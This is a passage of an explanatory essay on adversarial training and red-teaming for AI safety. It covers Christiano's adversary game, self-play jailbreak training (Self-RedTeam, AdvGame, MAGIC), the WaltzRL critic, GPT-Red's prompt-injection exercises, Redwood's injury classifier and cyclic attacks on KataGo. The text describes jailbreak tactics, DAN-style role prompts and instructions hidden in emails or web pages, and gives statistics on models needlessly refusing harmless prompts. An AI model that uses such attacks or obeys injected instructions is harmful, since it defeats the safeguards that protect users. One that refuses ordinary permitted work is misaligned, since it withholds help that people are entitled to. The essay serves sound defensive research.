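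Like the 3/*n* bound, the method assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same source. It can also warn the overseer that a failure is coming without producing the example that adversarial training needs.

### Training the adversary

Christiano proposes training an adversary to find failures instead of searching for them exhaustively. The system and the adversary play a game in which they take turns. The system acts as it would in use, and the adversary acts as the environment by choosing what the system observes next. The adversary wins if the judge finds the finished transcript catastrophic, and otherwise the system wins.

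When the adversary wins, the transcript goes into the system's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1. When the adversary loses, it receives −1 and the system's training data don't change. The overseer chooses a number *N* and lets the system begin a real episode only after the adversary has lost *N* games in a row. Both sides learn as they play, so the adversary gets better at finding failures and the system at avoiding them.

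Suppose that *N* is 3,000. By the 3/*n* bound, an adversary that has lost 3,000 games in a row probably has an attack success rate (the share of its attempts that produce the failure it seeks) below one in a thousand. The bound is only rough here, since the adversary keeps changing between games. If the adversary finds failures a thousand times as often as ordinary use would, this result suggests a failure rate in use below one in a million, but if it does no better than chance, the overseer has learned no more than from 3,000 random tests. Nobody can measure the adversary's advantage on failures that have not been found.

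An adversary can have a very large advantage over random testing for failures that can be found. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid's entire training.

Because the agent almost never failed, the adversary could learn little from it and was trained instead on records of earlier versions, which had fallen more often. A neural network learned from these records to predict how likely the agent was to fall from a given starting position. The adversary then drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. It typically needed 33 episodes, and the median improvement over random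 testing was 3,100-fold across five versions of the experiment. In a driving simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall, the improvement was 198-fold.

The gain on the humanoid was smaller when measured in hours, because the researchers also had to train the predictor. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the adversary took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training.

The researchers also tried a simpler adversary that replayed the starting positions from which the agent had fallen during training. It usually found a fall on the humanoid in about 10,000 episodes. In one case, though, the agent had learned to handle every position on the list but still fell from others, which the replays would never have revealed. The trained adversary can find failures from positions not on the list, but it still depends on the final agent failing in ways related to those of its earlier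 versions, so its predictor would not help find failures of an entirely new kind.

An adversary's attack success rate differs from the system's failure rate in use because the adversary picks dangerous situations on purpose. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each failure. If the adversary picks a certain starting position a thousand times as often as random testing would, a fall from that position counts as one thousandth of a fall. With this correction, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. The correction requires knowing how often each situation occurs in use, which the researchers knew because they had programmed the simulator.

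Their experiment was easier than Christiano's game in two other ways. The adversary chose only the starting position, from positions that could occur normally, so nobody had to decide whether the agent's observations were plausible. The simulator also detected each fall, so no judge had to determine whether the agent had failed.

Christiano hopes the adversary will be good enough that if it can't produce a catastrophic transcript, the real environment can't either. He does not think the method can work on its own, partly because an adversary cannot stage every failure, but he expects it can be combined with other techniques.

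### The argument in five premises

With exhaustive search, the guarantee depended on a safe policy existing, on the judge being right and on the system learning from its failures. An adversary tries only a tiny share of the possible situations, and a critic raises only some of the possible objections, so the overseer also has to rely on what the second agent looks for and what it is able to find. For both kinds of second agent, the argument that a system is reliable if it survives their scrutiny has five premises:

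1. The overseer rewards the second agent for real failures, and not for something that is easier to produce.
2. The second agent finds the failures that real use would bring about.
3. The judge recognises a failure when the second agent shows it one.
4. Correcting the system removes that failure and others like it.
5. The second agent does not share the system's blind spots.

If all five hold, and the second agent has searched hard without finding any more failures, the overseer has good reason to expect that the system will not fail in use.

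## What each agent is rewarded for, and what equilibrium guarantees

The argument's first premise is that the overseer rewards the second agent for finding real failures. Researchers have to write that reward as a formula to train an adversary or a critic, and they disagree about how much it should conflict with the system's reward.

In most of their recent experiments, a language model has to refuse requests, called prompts, that ask for help with something harmful. It should refuse even if the user disguises the request, for example as a line in a play. Researchers call such a disguise a jailbreak. The model should also answer harmless prompts that only look suspicious, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

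### One model on both sides

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both system and adversary. The adversary rewrites a plain request to make it more deceptive, and the system answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the adversary's reasoning. Another model, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

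Half of the original requests are harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files. The other half are similar in form but harmless, such as one for a program that reads public government files. The adversary has to make the harmless requests look suspicious while keeping them harmless, and it is rewarded if the system refuses them.

The system gains *h* points for a harmless answer and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *f* points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses *f* for doing the opposite. The adversary's score is the system's score with the sign reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. With *h* = 1 and *f* = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the scores are:

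| Prompt | Answer | System | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | The harmful help requested | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The harmless prompts are there to stop the system from refusing everything. If every prompt were harmful, a system that always refused would score 1.5 each time, the maximum. When half the prompts are harmless, a system that always refuses averages only 1, while one that can tell the two kinds apart averages 1.5.

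Training also includes two smaller rewards. Both agents earn one for separating their private reasoning from their answer in the required format. The adversary earns another for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Otherwise it could make every prompt harmful, and the system would again do best by refusing everything.

### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove their theorem for a simpler version of the game. The judge gives each answer a score between −1 and 1, which is negative if the answer is unsafe. The system tries to raise the average score and the adversary tries to lower it. A refusal always scores zero, because it is safe but unhelpful. They show that if the two agents reach a Nash equilibrium, the system's expected score is at least zero on every prompt.

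Let *V*(*A*, *D*) be the expected score when the adversary uses strategy *A* and the system uses strategy *D*, and let (*A*\*, *D*\*) be the equilibrium. The proof has two steps:

1. The system could switch to refusing everything, which would score exactly zero. At equilibrium it cannot gain by switching, so *V*(*A*\*, *D*\*) ≥ 0.
2. The adversary could switch to sending one particular prompt *x* every time. It cannot gain by switching either, so the system's expected score on *x* is at least *V*(*A*\*, *D*\*), and therefore at least zero.

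Since *x* could be any prompt, the result covers every jailbreak, including those nobody has thought of. The same argument works for the scores in the table if *h* is larger than *f*, because every refusal then scores above zero and every harmful answer scores below zero.

This seems to give the guarantee that Christiano wanted from an exhaustive search, without requiring the search. But the adversary is in equilibrium only if no other prompt would serve it better, so an overseer could not confirm the equilibrium without somehow ruling out all the other prompts.

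Like Christiano's procedure, the proof requires an option that is safe whatever the adversary does. A chatbot can nearly always refuse, but a self-driving car in the middle of a junction has no equivalent, since stopping there may cause an accident.

### Disasters that an average can hide

Liu and colleagues state their theorem more strongly, as a guarantee that the answer to every prompt is safe. Their proof assumes that the system gives one fixed answer to each prompt. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so the proof guarantees only their average score. Suppose that 1% of the answers score −1 and the rest score +0.5. The average is 0.485, which is above zero even though one answer in a hundred is unsafe. If safe answers score *g* and unsafe ones score −1, the average stays at or above zero as long as the unsafe share is no more than *g*/(1 + *g*). For *g* = 0.5, up to a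 third of the answers can be unsafe.

At equilibrium, a system can behave like this only on prompts that the adversary doesn't send, because on the others it would score more by replacing its unsafe answers with refusals. Suppose the adversary always sends the same blatantly harmful request. The system refuses, which is the best possible answer and scores zero. It would answer some second prompt with the mixture that averages 0.485. The adversary would do worse by switching to the second prompt, and the system gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives. The two are therefore in equilibrium, and the 1% rate of disasters on the second prompt remains. A system that refuses every prompt, harmless or not, would also be in equilibrium with this adversary.

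*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter definition. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the system must give the best possible answer to every prompt, whether or not the adversary ever sends it. Such a system has no chance of giving an unsafe answer, because it could score higher on that prompt by refusing. *MAGIC* acknowledges that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models. Its training improves one agent at a time while holding the other fixed, and the system still learns only from prompts it receives.

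### From the theorem to a trained model

In all these results, "safe" means safe according to the judge. To check that their model had not just learned WildGuard's quirks, Liu and colleagues trained another version with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. This version did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, including ones that WildGuard scored. If the gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, training with a different judge should have made WildGuard's scores worse. The test cannot detect harmful answers that both judges accept.

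The small rewards for format and for faithful rewriting also break the theorem's zero-sum assumption, because one agent can earn them without the other losing anything. Liu and colleagues interpret them as soft versions of rules about which strategies each agent may use. As the penalties for breaking the rules grow, the game approaches a zero-sum game played within those rules, and they say the theorem applies unchanged to that game.

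However, one of the listed rules forbids the system from refusing harmless prompts, and the proof relies on the system being free to refuse everything. The proof would still work if it assumed instead that some permitted strategy refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one safely. But a real system has to learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and the adversary's role is to make that difficult.

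The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and the results suggest that it did not. The WildJailbreak collection of prompts includes harmful requests disguised with tactics taken from real conversations with chatbots. After training with Self-RedTeam, the attack success rate on these requests fell from 86.4% to 48.9% for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and from 67.5% to 21.4% for a Llama model with 8 billion. At the equilibrium in the theorem, all of these attacks would fail. The theorem gives developers a reason to choose this reward, but they still have to measure how safe the resulting model is.

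### Fixed opponents and learning opponents

The theorem assumes that each agent can respond to the other. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by holding one side fixed.

When only the adversary learned, it ended up using a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, but when both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. An adversary that finds a weakness in a fixed system can keep exploiting it and has little reason to look for another.

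The effect was less consistent when only the system learned, using a fixed set of attacks. The next table compares attack success rates (%) on WildJailbreak and on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without any rules. Both versions of each model were also trained on ordinary conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed attacks | WildJailbreak, learning adversary | DAN, fixed attacks | DAN, learning adversary |
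|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

The learning adversary helped all four models on WildJailbreak but none on DAN. The requests the adversary rewrote during training also came from WildJailbreak, though from a different part of the collection. Its benefit may therefore be limited to attacks similar to those it generates.

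Wen, He and colleagues found that training the adversary had a different benefit, mainly making the system better at recognising harmless prompts. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often against the system trained with a fixed adversary (12.7%) than against the one trained with the full method (19.8%). But the fixed-adversary system answered only 81.2% of a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

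Removing a model's safety training is not enough to make it a good adversary, according to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). The model becomes willing to write attacks, but it still has to learn which ones work on the system it faces. Even an adversary that learns can settle on a narrow class of attacks if it always faces the same system. This often happened in preliminary runs of an adversary that OpenAI trained to attack its own models, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026). Facing many systems with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to probe each one.

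### Opposed rewards that do not cancel out

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that a zero-sum reward makes the adversary's task too easy. They want the system to comply with harmless requests and to deflect harmful ones by replying with safe, related information. If the adversary is rewarded whenever the system does badly, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

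Their method, AdvGame, swaps the two goals. On a harmful request, the system earns its reward for deflecting and the adversary earns its reward if the system complies. On a harmless request, the system earns its reward for complying and the adversary if the system deflects. Suppose a judge marks answers to a harmful request out of ten, with the following illustrative results:

| Answer to a harmful request | System's reward (deflection) | Adversary's reward if zero-sum | Adversary's reward if swapped (compliance) |
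|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| The harmful help requested | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the adversary gets the same reward for provoking gibberish as for provoking harmful help, and gibberish may be much easier to provoke. With swapped rewards, the adversary gets nothing for gibberish. To earn a reward, it has to make the system mistake one kind of request for the other, which is the failure the overseer wants to find.

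How far the objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its judge, WildGuard, labels gibberish. If WildGuard considers it neither harmful nor a refusal, the system earns 0.5 under the earlier scores for answering a harmful prompt with gibberish. The adversary does better than it would against a refusal, but much worse than if it had obtained harmful help. Gibberish in reply to a harmless prompt would earn the system the full 1.5, so the rewards could encourage useless answers to such prompts. Training on the game alone did reduce helpfulness, lowering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate in a general helpfulness test from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues restored it by mixing in training on ordinary conversation.

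*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also has one model play both sides, defends zero-sum rewards. It argues that exact opposition stabilises training and rules out solutions in which both agents' rewards rise together. Swapped rewards leave some room for such solutions. Paulus and colleagues' instructions to their judge allow an informative answer that leaks minor practical details to score six or seven out of ten for deflection. The same answer might earn the adversary a few points for compliance, so both agents could be rewarded fairly well for a slightly harmful answer.

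The researchers also object to using one model for both roles. The two goals pull the same weights in opposite directions, and the model may end up refusing to write attacks at all. They add that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is itself unsafe to release. AdvGame therefore trains two separate models, which may also make the adversary less likely to share the system's blind spots.

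### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Paulus and colleagues also changed how the judge works. Models are not very good at scoring answers consistently, but they are better at choosing the better of two. In AdvGame, the adversary writes two versions of each request, and the judge rejects any version that changes the request's meaning. The system answers each remaining version twice. The judge chooses the better of the two answers, and training makes answers like it more likely. The judge then compares the adversary's two versions by the better answer each received, so the adversary has to succeed against the better of the system's two answers.

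A standard formula connects the judge's choices to rewards. If two answers have rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that the judge prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Only the difference matters, so the judge doesn't have to score each answer on an absolute scale.

To test this choice, the researchers had the judge score one answer at a time. Both agents' rewards looked better than before during training, but the finished system was much worse, with an attack success rate of 30.8% on WildJailbreak compared with 8.5%. This would be expected if the agents had learned to exploit errors in the scores.

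### AdvGame against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on WildJailbreak, DAN and HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests. The first three columns of results give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the percentage of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered. They used a different judge from Liu and colleagues, so the two sets of figures for Self-RedTeam do not match.

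| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 |

AdvGame did much better with Qwen, though it led to a few more needless refusals. Results with Llama were mixed. AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN, and both methods produced a model that refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. The researchers attribute this to the Llama adversary, which they think was too weak to write a wide enough range of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. A model trained on few such prompts has little opportunity to learn to answer them.

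They also tried attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR, which keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the model's replies, succeeded on 37.2% of the requests with Self-RedTeam's Qwen model and 7.2% with AdvGame's. GCG, which searches for often unreadable strings of characters, did slightly better against AdvGame (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). AdvGame penalises its adversary for writing very differently from the original model, so its training doesn't include strings like these.

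It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from swapping the rewards, because AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several other ways. None of the paper's tests restored zero-sum rewards while leaving everything else unchanged. One variant kept the swapped rewards and separate models but used individual scores and a training method closer to Self-RedTeam's. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 22.3%, about halfway between the two methods. AdvGame also generates its training examples from a running average of each model's recent weights. Without this averaging, the attack success rate rose to 49.5%, worse than Self-RedTeam's.

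The results of Wen, He and colleagues suggest that using separate models may matter more. They trained two models with a reward that was zero-sum except for a small bonus for the adversary's format. On WildJailbreak, their Qwen system had an attack success rate of 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. This comparison is also confounded, because they first taught their adversary a set of known tactics and used a different judge in training. The gibberish objection is a sound argument against careless zero-sum rewards, but these experiments do not show that a zero-sum game with a good judge must do worse.

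### An equilibrium without a safety guarantee

Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They get this result from a penalty on each agent for moving away from the model it started as, and the same penalty prevents the equilibrium from being perfectly safe. If the original model gave an answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*), the system at equilibrium gives it with a probability proportional to

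π₀(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/β),

where *R*(*y*) is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential is never zero, so any harmful answer that the original model could give remains possible.

Harmful answers may become very rare. The researchers set β, the penalty's weight, to 0.1. If a safe answer's reward exceeds a harmful one's by 1, which corresponds to a judge preferring the safe answer 73% of the time, the odds of the harmful answer relative to the safe one fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A more consistent preference for the safe answer would reduce those odds much further, but even a slight preference for the harmful answer would increase them. Self-RedTeam uses a similar penalty in practice, but its theorem leaves the penalty out.

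The calculation also assumes that the system at equilibrium knows the original request and whether it was harmful. But the trained system sees only the adversary's rewritten prompt and has to infer both. The calculation therefore leaves out the hardest part of the system's job, since the adversary's aim is to disguise the request.

### Paying a critic for improvement

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WaltzRL, a method in which the agents cooperate instead of opposing each other. The second agent is a critic that helps the system improve its answers, and the two keep working together after training.

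The system drafts an answer, and the critic labels it as unsafe, as a needless refusal, or as neither. If the critic finds a fault, it sends advice and the system writes a new answer. For example, a system might refuse to answer "How can I steal someone's heart?" because it takes the question literally, and the critic could explain what the user means.

The system earns 1 point for an answer that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The critic's main reward is the improvement *I*, which is the new answer's score minus the draft's. *I* is 1 if the advice fixes a bad draft, −1 if it spoils a good one, and 0 if it makes no difference. The critic's whole reward is

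*L*(α*I* + λ) + γ*F*,

where *L* is 1 if the critic labelled the draft correctly and 0 otherwise, *F* is 1 if its output has the right format, and α, λ and γ are weights.

Training rewards the critic for how much the answer improves, so the critic gets no credit for answers that would have been good anyway. When the researchers rewarded it for the quality of the new answer instead, 11.5% of answers on WildJailbreak were unsafe, compared with 4.6% for the full method. Training also rewards the system for good drafts, so it has no incentive to leave mistakes for the critic to fix.

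The reward includes the factor *L* because the critic's labels decide whether it intervenes. Without *L*, the critic could earn the improvement reward for useful advice even if it had labelled the draft wrongly. In a test without *L*, the critic's advice was still useful, but its labels became less accurate during training. In use, a critic with poor labels interrupts good answers and lets bad ones through, however good its advice is.

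In the first of two training stages, only the critic learns, and it receives a reward of λ for each correct label. In the second, the system learns too, and most of its drafts soon become acceptable. A critic rewarded for correct labels could then score well by approving everything, so this stage sets λ to zero.

This creates a small flaw in the second-stage reward, which does not penalize the critic when a false alarm spoils a good draft. The improvement is −1, but *L* is zero because the label was wrong, so the critic earns zero, the same as if it had left the draft alone. Only the habits learned in the first stage discourage false alarms. These seem to have been enough for ordinary use, since the trained critic intervened on 6.7% of general requests, compared with 42.6% before training.

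### How much the critic contributed

With the full method, unsafe answers from a Llama model fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, and needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The other conditions that Zhang and colleagues tested show how much of this was due to the critic:

| Method | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak (%) | Needless refusals, OR-Bench (%) |
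|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| System trained alone, no critic | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| Untrained system and critic | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Untrained system, trained critic | 8.1 | 22.4 |
| Both trained together | 4.6 | 9.9 |

Training the system alone, on the same reward, accounted for nearly all of the drop in needless refusals. The critic made more difference to safety, cutting the remaining unsafe answers by about two thirds.

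The researchers also replaced the critic with a fixed sentence that correctly told the untrained system whether its draft was unsafe or a needless refusal. This reduced unsafe answers to 10.6% but left needless refusals at 28.2%. A model that has judged a request dangerous apparently needs a reason to revise that judgment, not just an instruction to be more helpful.

WaltzRL has no adversary and takes its training prompts from fixed collections, so no agent searches for new kinds of jailbreak. Both agents' rewards also depend on the same judge's approval. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the critic can earn a reward for advice that led to it. A critic in a zero-sum game, like Christiano's team B, would have a reason to point out the harm.

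Equilibrium does not guarantee that the critic is useful. Suppose the system ignores all advice and the critic gives none worth following. The critic gains nothing by giving better advice, since the system would ignore it, and the system gains nothing by starting to listen, so the two are in equilibrium. WaltzRL avoided this outcome because the original Llama model already followed advice fairly well, as the results for the untrained pair show.

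### Choosing a reward

OpenAI's rewards for GPT-Red vary with the task. In many exercises, the adversary hides instructions in something the system will read, such as an email or a web page. Wallace and colleagues reward the adversary if the system follows those instructions, and the system if it ignores them and finishes the job its user requested. If the system ignores the attack but fails to do its job, neither earns anything, so the game is not zero-sum and the system cannot succeed by doing nothing.

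For harmful requests, the researchers use directly opposed rewards. A judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and the adversary tries to raise this score while the system tries to lower it. To keep the adversary from scoring too easily, the researchers reject prompts that no real user would plausibly write and prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask the system to translate it, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer. These rules have much the same purpose as Christiano's ties, which deny team B a reward for winning by tricks.

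The three kinds of reward protect the overseer from different problems:

| Reward | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Answers that benefit both agents at the overseer's expense | Cheap wins such as gibberish, and failures on prompts that the adversary does not send |
| Opposed, with swapped goals | An adversary that wins by ruining answers | Slightly harmful answers that earn both agents some reward, and unsafe answers that stay possible at equilibrium |
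| Shared | A critic that objects to good answers in order to win | Errors of the judge that benefit both agents, and attacks missing from the training prompts |

An overseer could combine these designs. An adversary with swapped goals could write the prompts while a critic, rewarded for improvement, helped the system answer them. The adversary would supply the new attacks that WaltzRL lacks, and it would have to get past both the system and the critic to succeed. All three agents would still depend on the judge.

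## Whether repeated attack and repair runs out of failures

Christiano's procedure permits deployment once the adversary has stopped finding failures. The adversary must eventually stop if the set of policies is finite and the search is exhaustive. There is no such proof for a trained adversary and ordinary retraining, so researchers have had to run the loop to find out whether the adversary stops finding failures. The outcome depends largely on the argument's fourth premise, that correcting one failure also removes others like it.

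Repeated attack and repair can have three results. The known attack may stop working, new attacks may take more time or computing power to find, or no attack may remain. Only the last is good enough when a failure would be catastrophic. Checking whether a known attack still works is easy, because it can be replayed. To measure how much harder new attacks are to find, somebody has to attack the repaired system afresh and record the time or computing power used. No experiment of limited size can prove that no attack remains, but finding a single new one is enough to disprove it.

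### A filter for injuries in fiction

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood Research's attempt to build a system with no failures on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued fan fiction one sentence at a time. A sentence counted as a "catastrophe" if it described or implied a new physical injury, or made an existing one worse. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that each proposed sentence contained an injury, and the first model kept writing new sentences until the classifier accepted one. The researchers trained and attacked only the classifier.

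They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them, but nobody can write a program that defines them exactly. The judge therefore had to be human, as it would be for many real catastrophes.

The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of which contained an injury. In the first of three rounds of attack, contractors tried to write passages that contained an injury but received a low score from the classifier. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, the contractors used a search tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training passages respectively. Other contractors labelled all of them, and found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten ones, although the writers had submitted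 each as an injury the classifier had missed.

Even before these attacks, the filter rarely failed on ordinary text. The researchers tested it on 100,033 passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and it missed two. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, so it would have let through roughly 73,000 in all. About 0.003% of those contained an injury, compared with 2.4% without a filter.

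Most of this reliability came from a strict threshold. The filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This barely affected quality, because the first model could always write another sentence. When people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, close to the 50% that would mean no loss of quality. A self-driving car in traffic cannot keep generating new decisions until a classifier accepts one.

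After all three rounds of adversarial training, the classifier still missed two injuries, and Ziegler and colleagues estimated its failure rate at 0.002%, with large error bars. Two failures in 73,000 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.0003% and 0.01%. The test found too few failures to show whether the training made the classifier several times more reliable on ordinary text or no more reliable at all.

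The time needed to find a new failure gave a clearer result:

| Contractors' method | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the search tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The final classifier also blocked most of the passages that earlier classifiers had missed, and the passages it did miss usually got past the earlier ones too. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining failures had been there from the start, so the repairs had created few new ones.

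### What a doubled search time is worth

Suppose an overseer wanted each attack to take one person a working year, about 2,000 hours, instead of 26 minutes. The search time would have to double about twelve more times. Three rounds of attack had doubled it once, so at the same rate the overseer would need about 36 more. That would be enough only if later rounds were as productive as the first three, although each would start with failures that were harder to find.

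The failures that remained did seem milder. In one passage that fooled the original classifier, a character insists he is fine, and a friend replies that the injured hand is the only one he has. In one of the worst sampled passages that fooled the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. But a single researcher made this comparison, using ten passages per classifier.

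The contractors also had little reason to find anything worse. Their instructions were to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, and the easiest way to do this was to write something that barely counted as an injury. The first premise fails here because the overseer rewarded something easier to produce than a serious failure. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with other tactics, they found more blatant injuries. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes on a passage with a graphic injury and got it past the classifier, which put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

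On AXRP, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for many more nines of reliability, and he thought they had probably made little progress against some other kinds of attack. The researchers later said that they had fallen well short of their goal and that their first announcement had been too positive.

They also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the very cautious one, it accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of passages written with the tool, most of which contained injuries. They suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier becoming more likely to reject text that looked like the contractors' work. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting passages with the search tool, so contractors who found a trick could keep using it. More frequent retraining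 might have forced the contractors to look for new ones.

The researchers therefore did not regard the project as good evidence that adversarial training fails. The classifier was small, with 304 million weights, and often did not understand that somebody had been hurt. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but the team would learn little from that about a system that understands what it is doing and misbehaves anyway, which was the kind of failure that worried them most. They moved on to simpler tasks in which a computer could check for failures.

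### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The board game Go avoids several of these problems. A computer can determine who has won, so the judge is never wrong, and the best programs play far better than any human. Safety and usefulness also don't conflict, since a program that avoids blunders wins more games. Repeated repair should therefore be at least as likely to work in Go as anywhere else.

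In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo's 2022 network in 97% of games, even though the same adversary loses to human amateurs.

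The adversary wins with a cyclic attack, which *Adversarial policies in Go* explains with recorded games. The adversary places a group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the adversary starts to surround from outside. KataGo gets many chances to rescue its stones but doesn't take them, and it continues to rate its position highly. The adversary then captures the whole ring, which covers so much of the board that KataGo loses the game. Amateurs can copy the attack, and an experienced player can easily teach a beginner how to stop it.

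How often the attack works depends on how much KataGo searches possible continuations before each move. Each step of this search is called a visit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move. With thousands of visits, it looks further ahead and is more likely to detect that its ring is in danger.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary stopped winning, but new versions of it trained against the repaired program still won. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then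 prevents it from recapturing. The developer added examples of both attacks to the practice games in February 2024. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built larger, more oblong rings and beat the May 2024 network more than half the time.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

In a separate experiment, Tseng and colleagues carried out both the attacks and the repairs themselves, starting with the 2022 network and the adversary that had beaten it. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat the repaired version.

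After nine rounds, the final system beat every adversary it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. The researchers then trained a new adversary from an early version of the original one. It had never played any of the intermediate systems, so its position resembled that of an outsider attacking a finished product. The table shows how often various adversaries won. Its figures for the December 2023 network at 4,096 and 65,536 visits come from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

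| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27 |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91 |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger rings | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Newcomer | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds | Newcomer | 4,096 | 4 |
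| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the loop | 65,536 | 42 |

The new adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the system. At 256 visits, it needed less training to win more than 60% of its games than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the unrepaired KataGo. At that level of search, nine rounds of repair had apparently not increased the training a new attack required.

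The repairs did help when KataGo had more thinking time. The newcomer's win rate levelled off at only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired program at high visit counts. But the last adversary of the loop, which had adapted to one repaired system after another, still won 42% of games when KataGo used sixteen times as many visits. An overseer who had tested the final system only against the newcomer at 4,096 visits would have missed this and might have thought the problem nearly solved.

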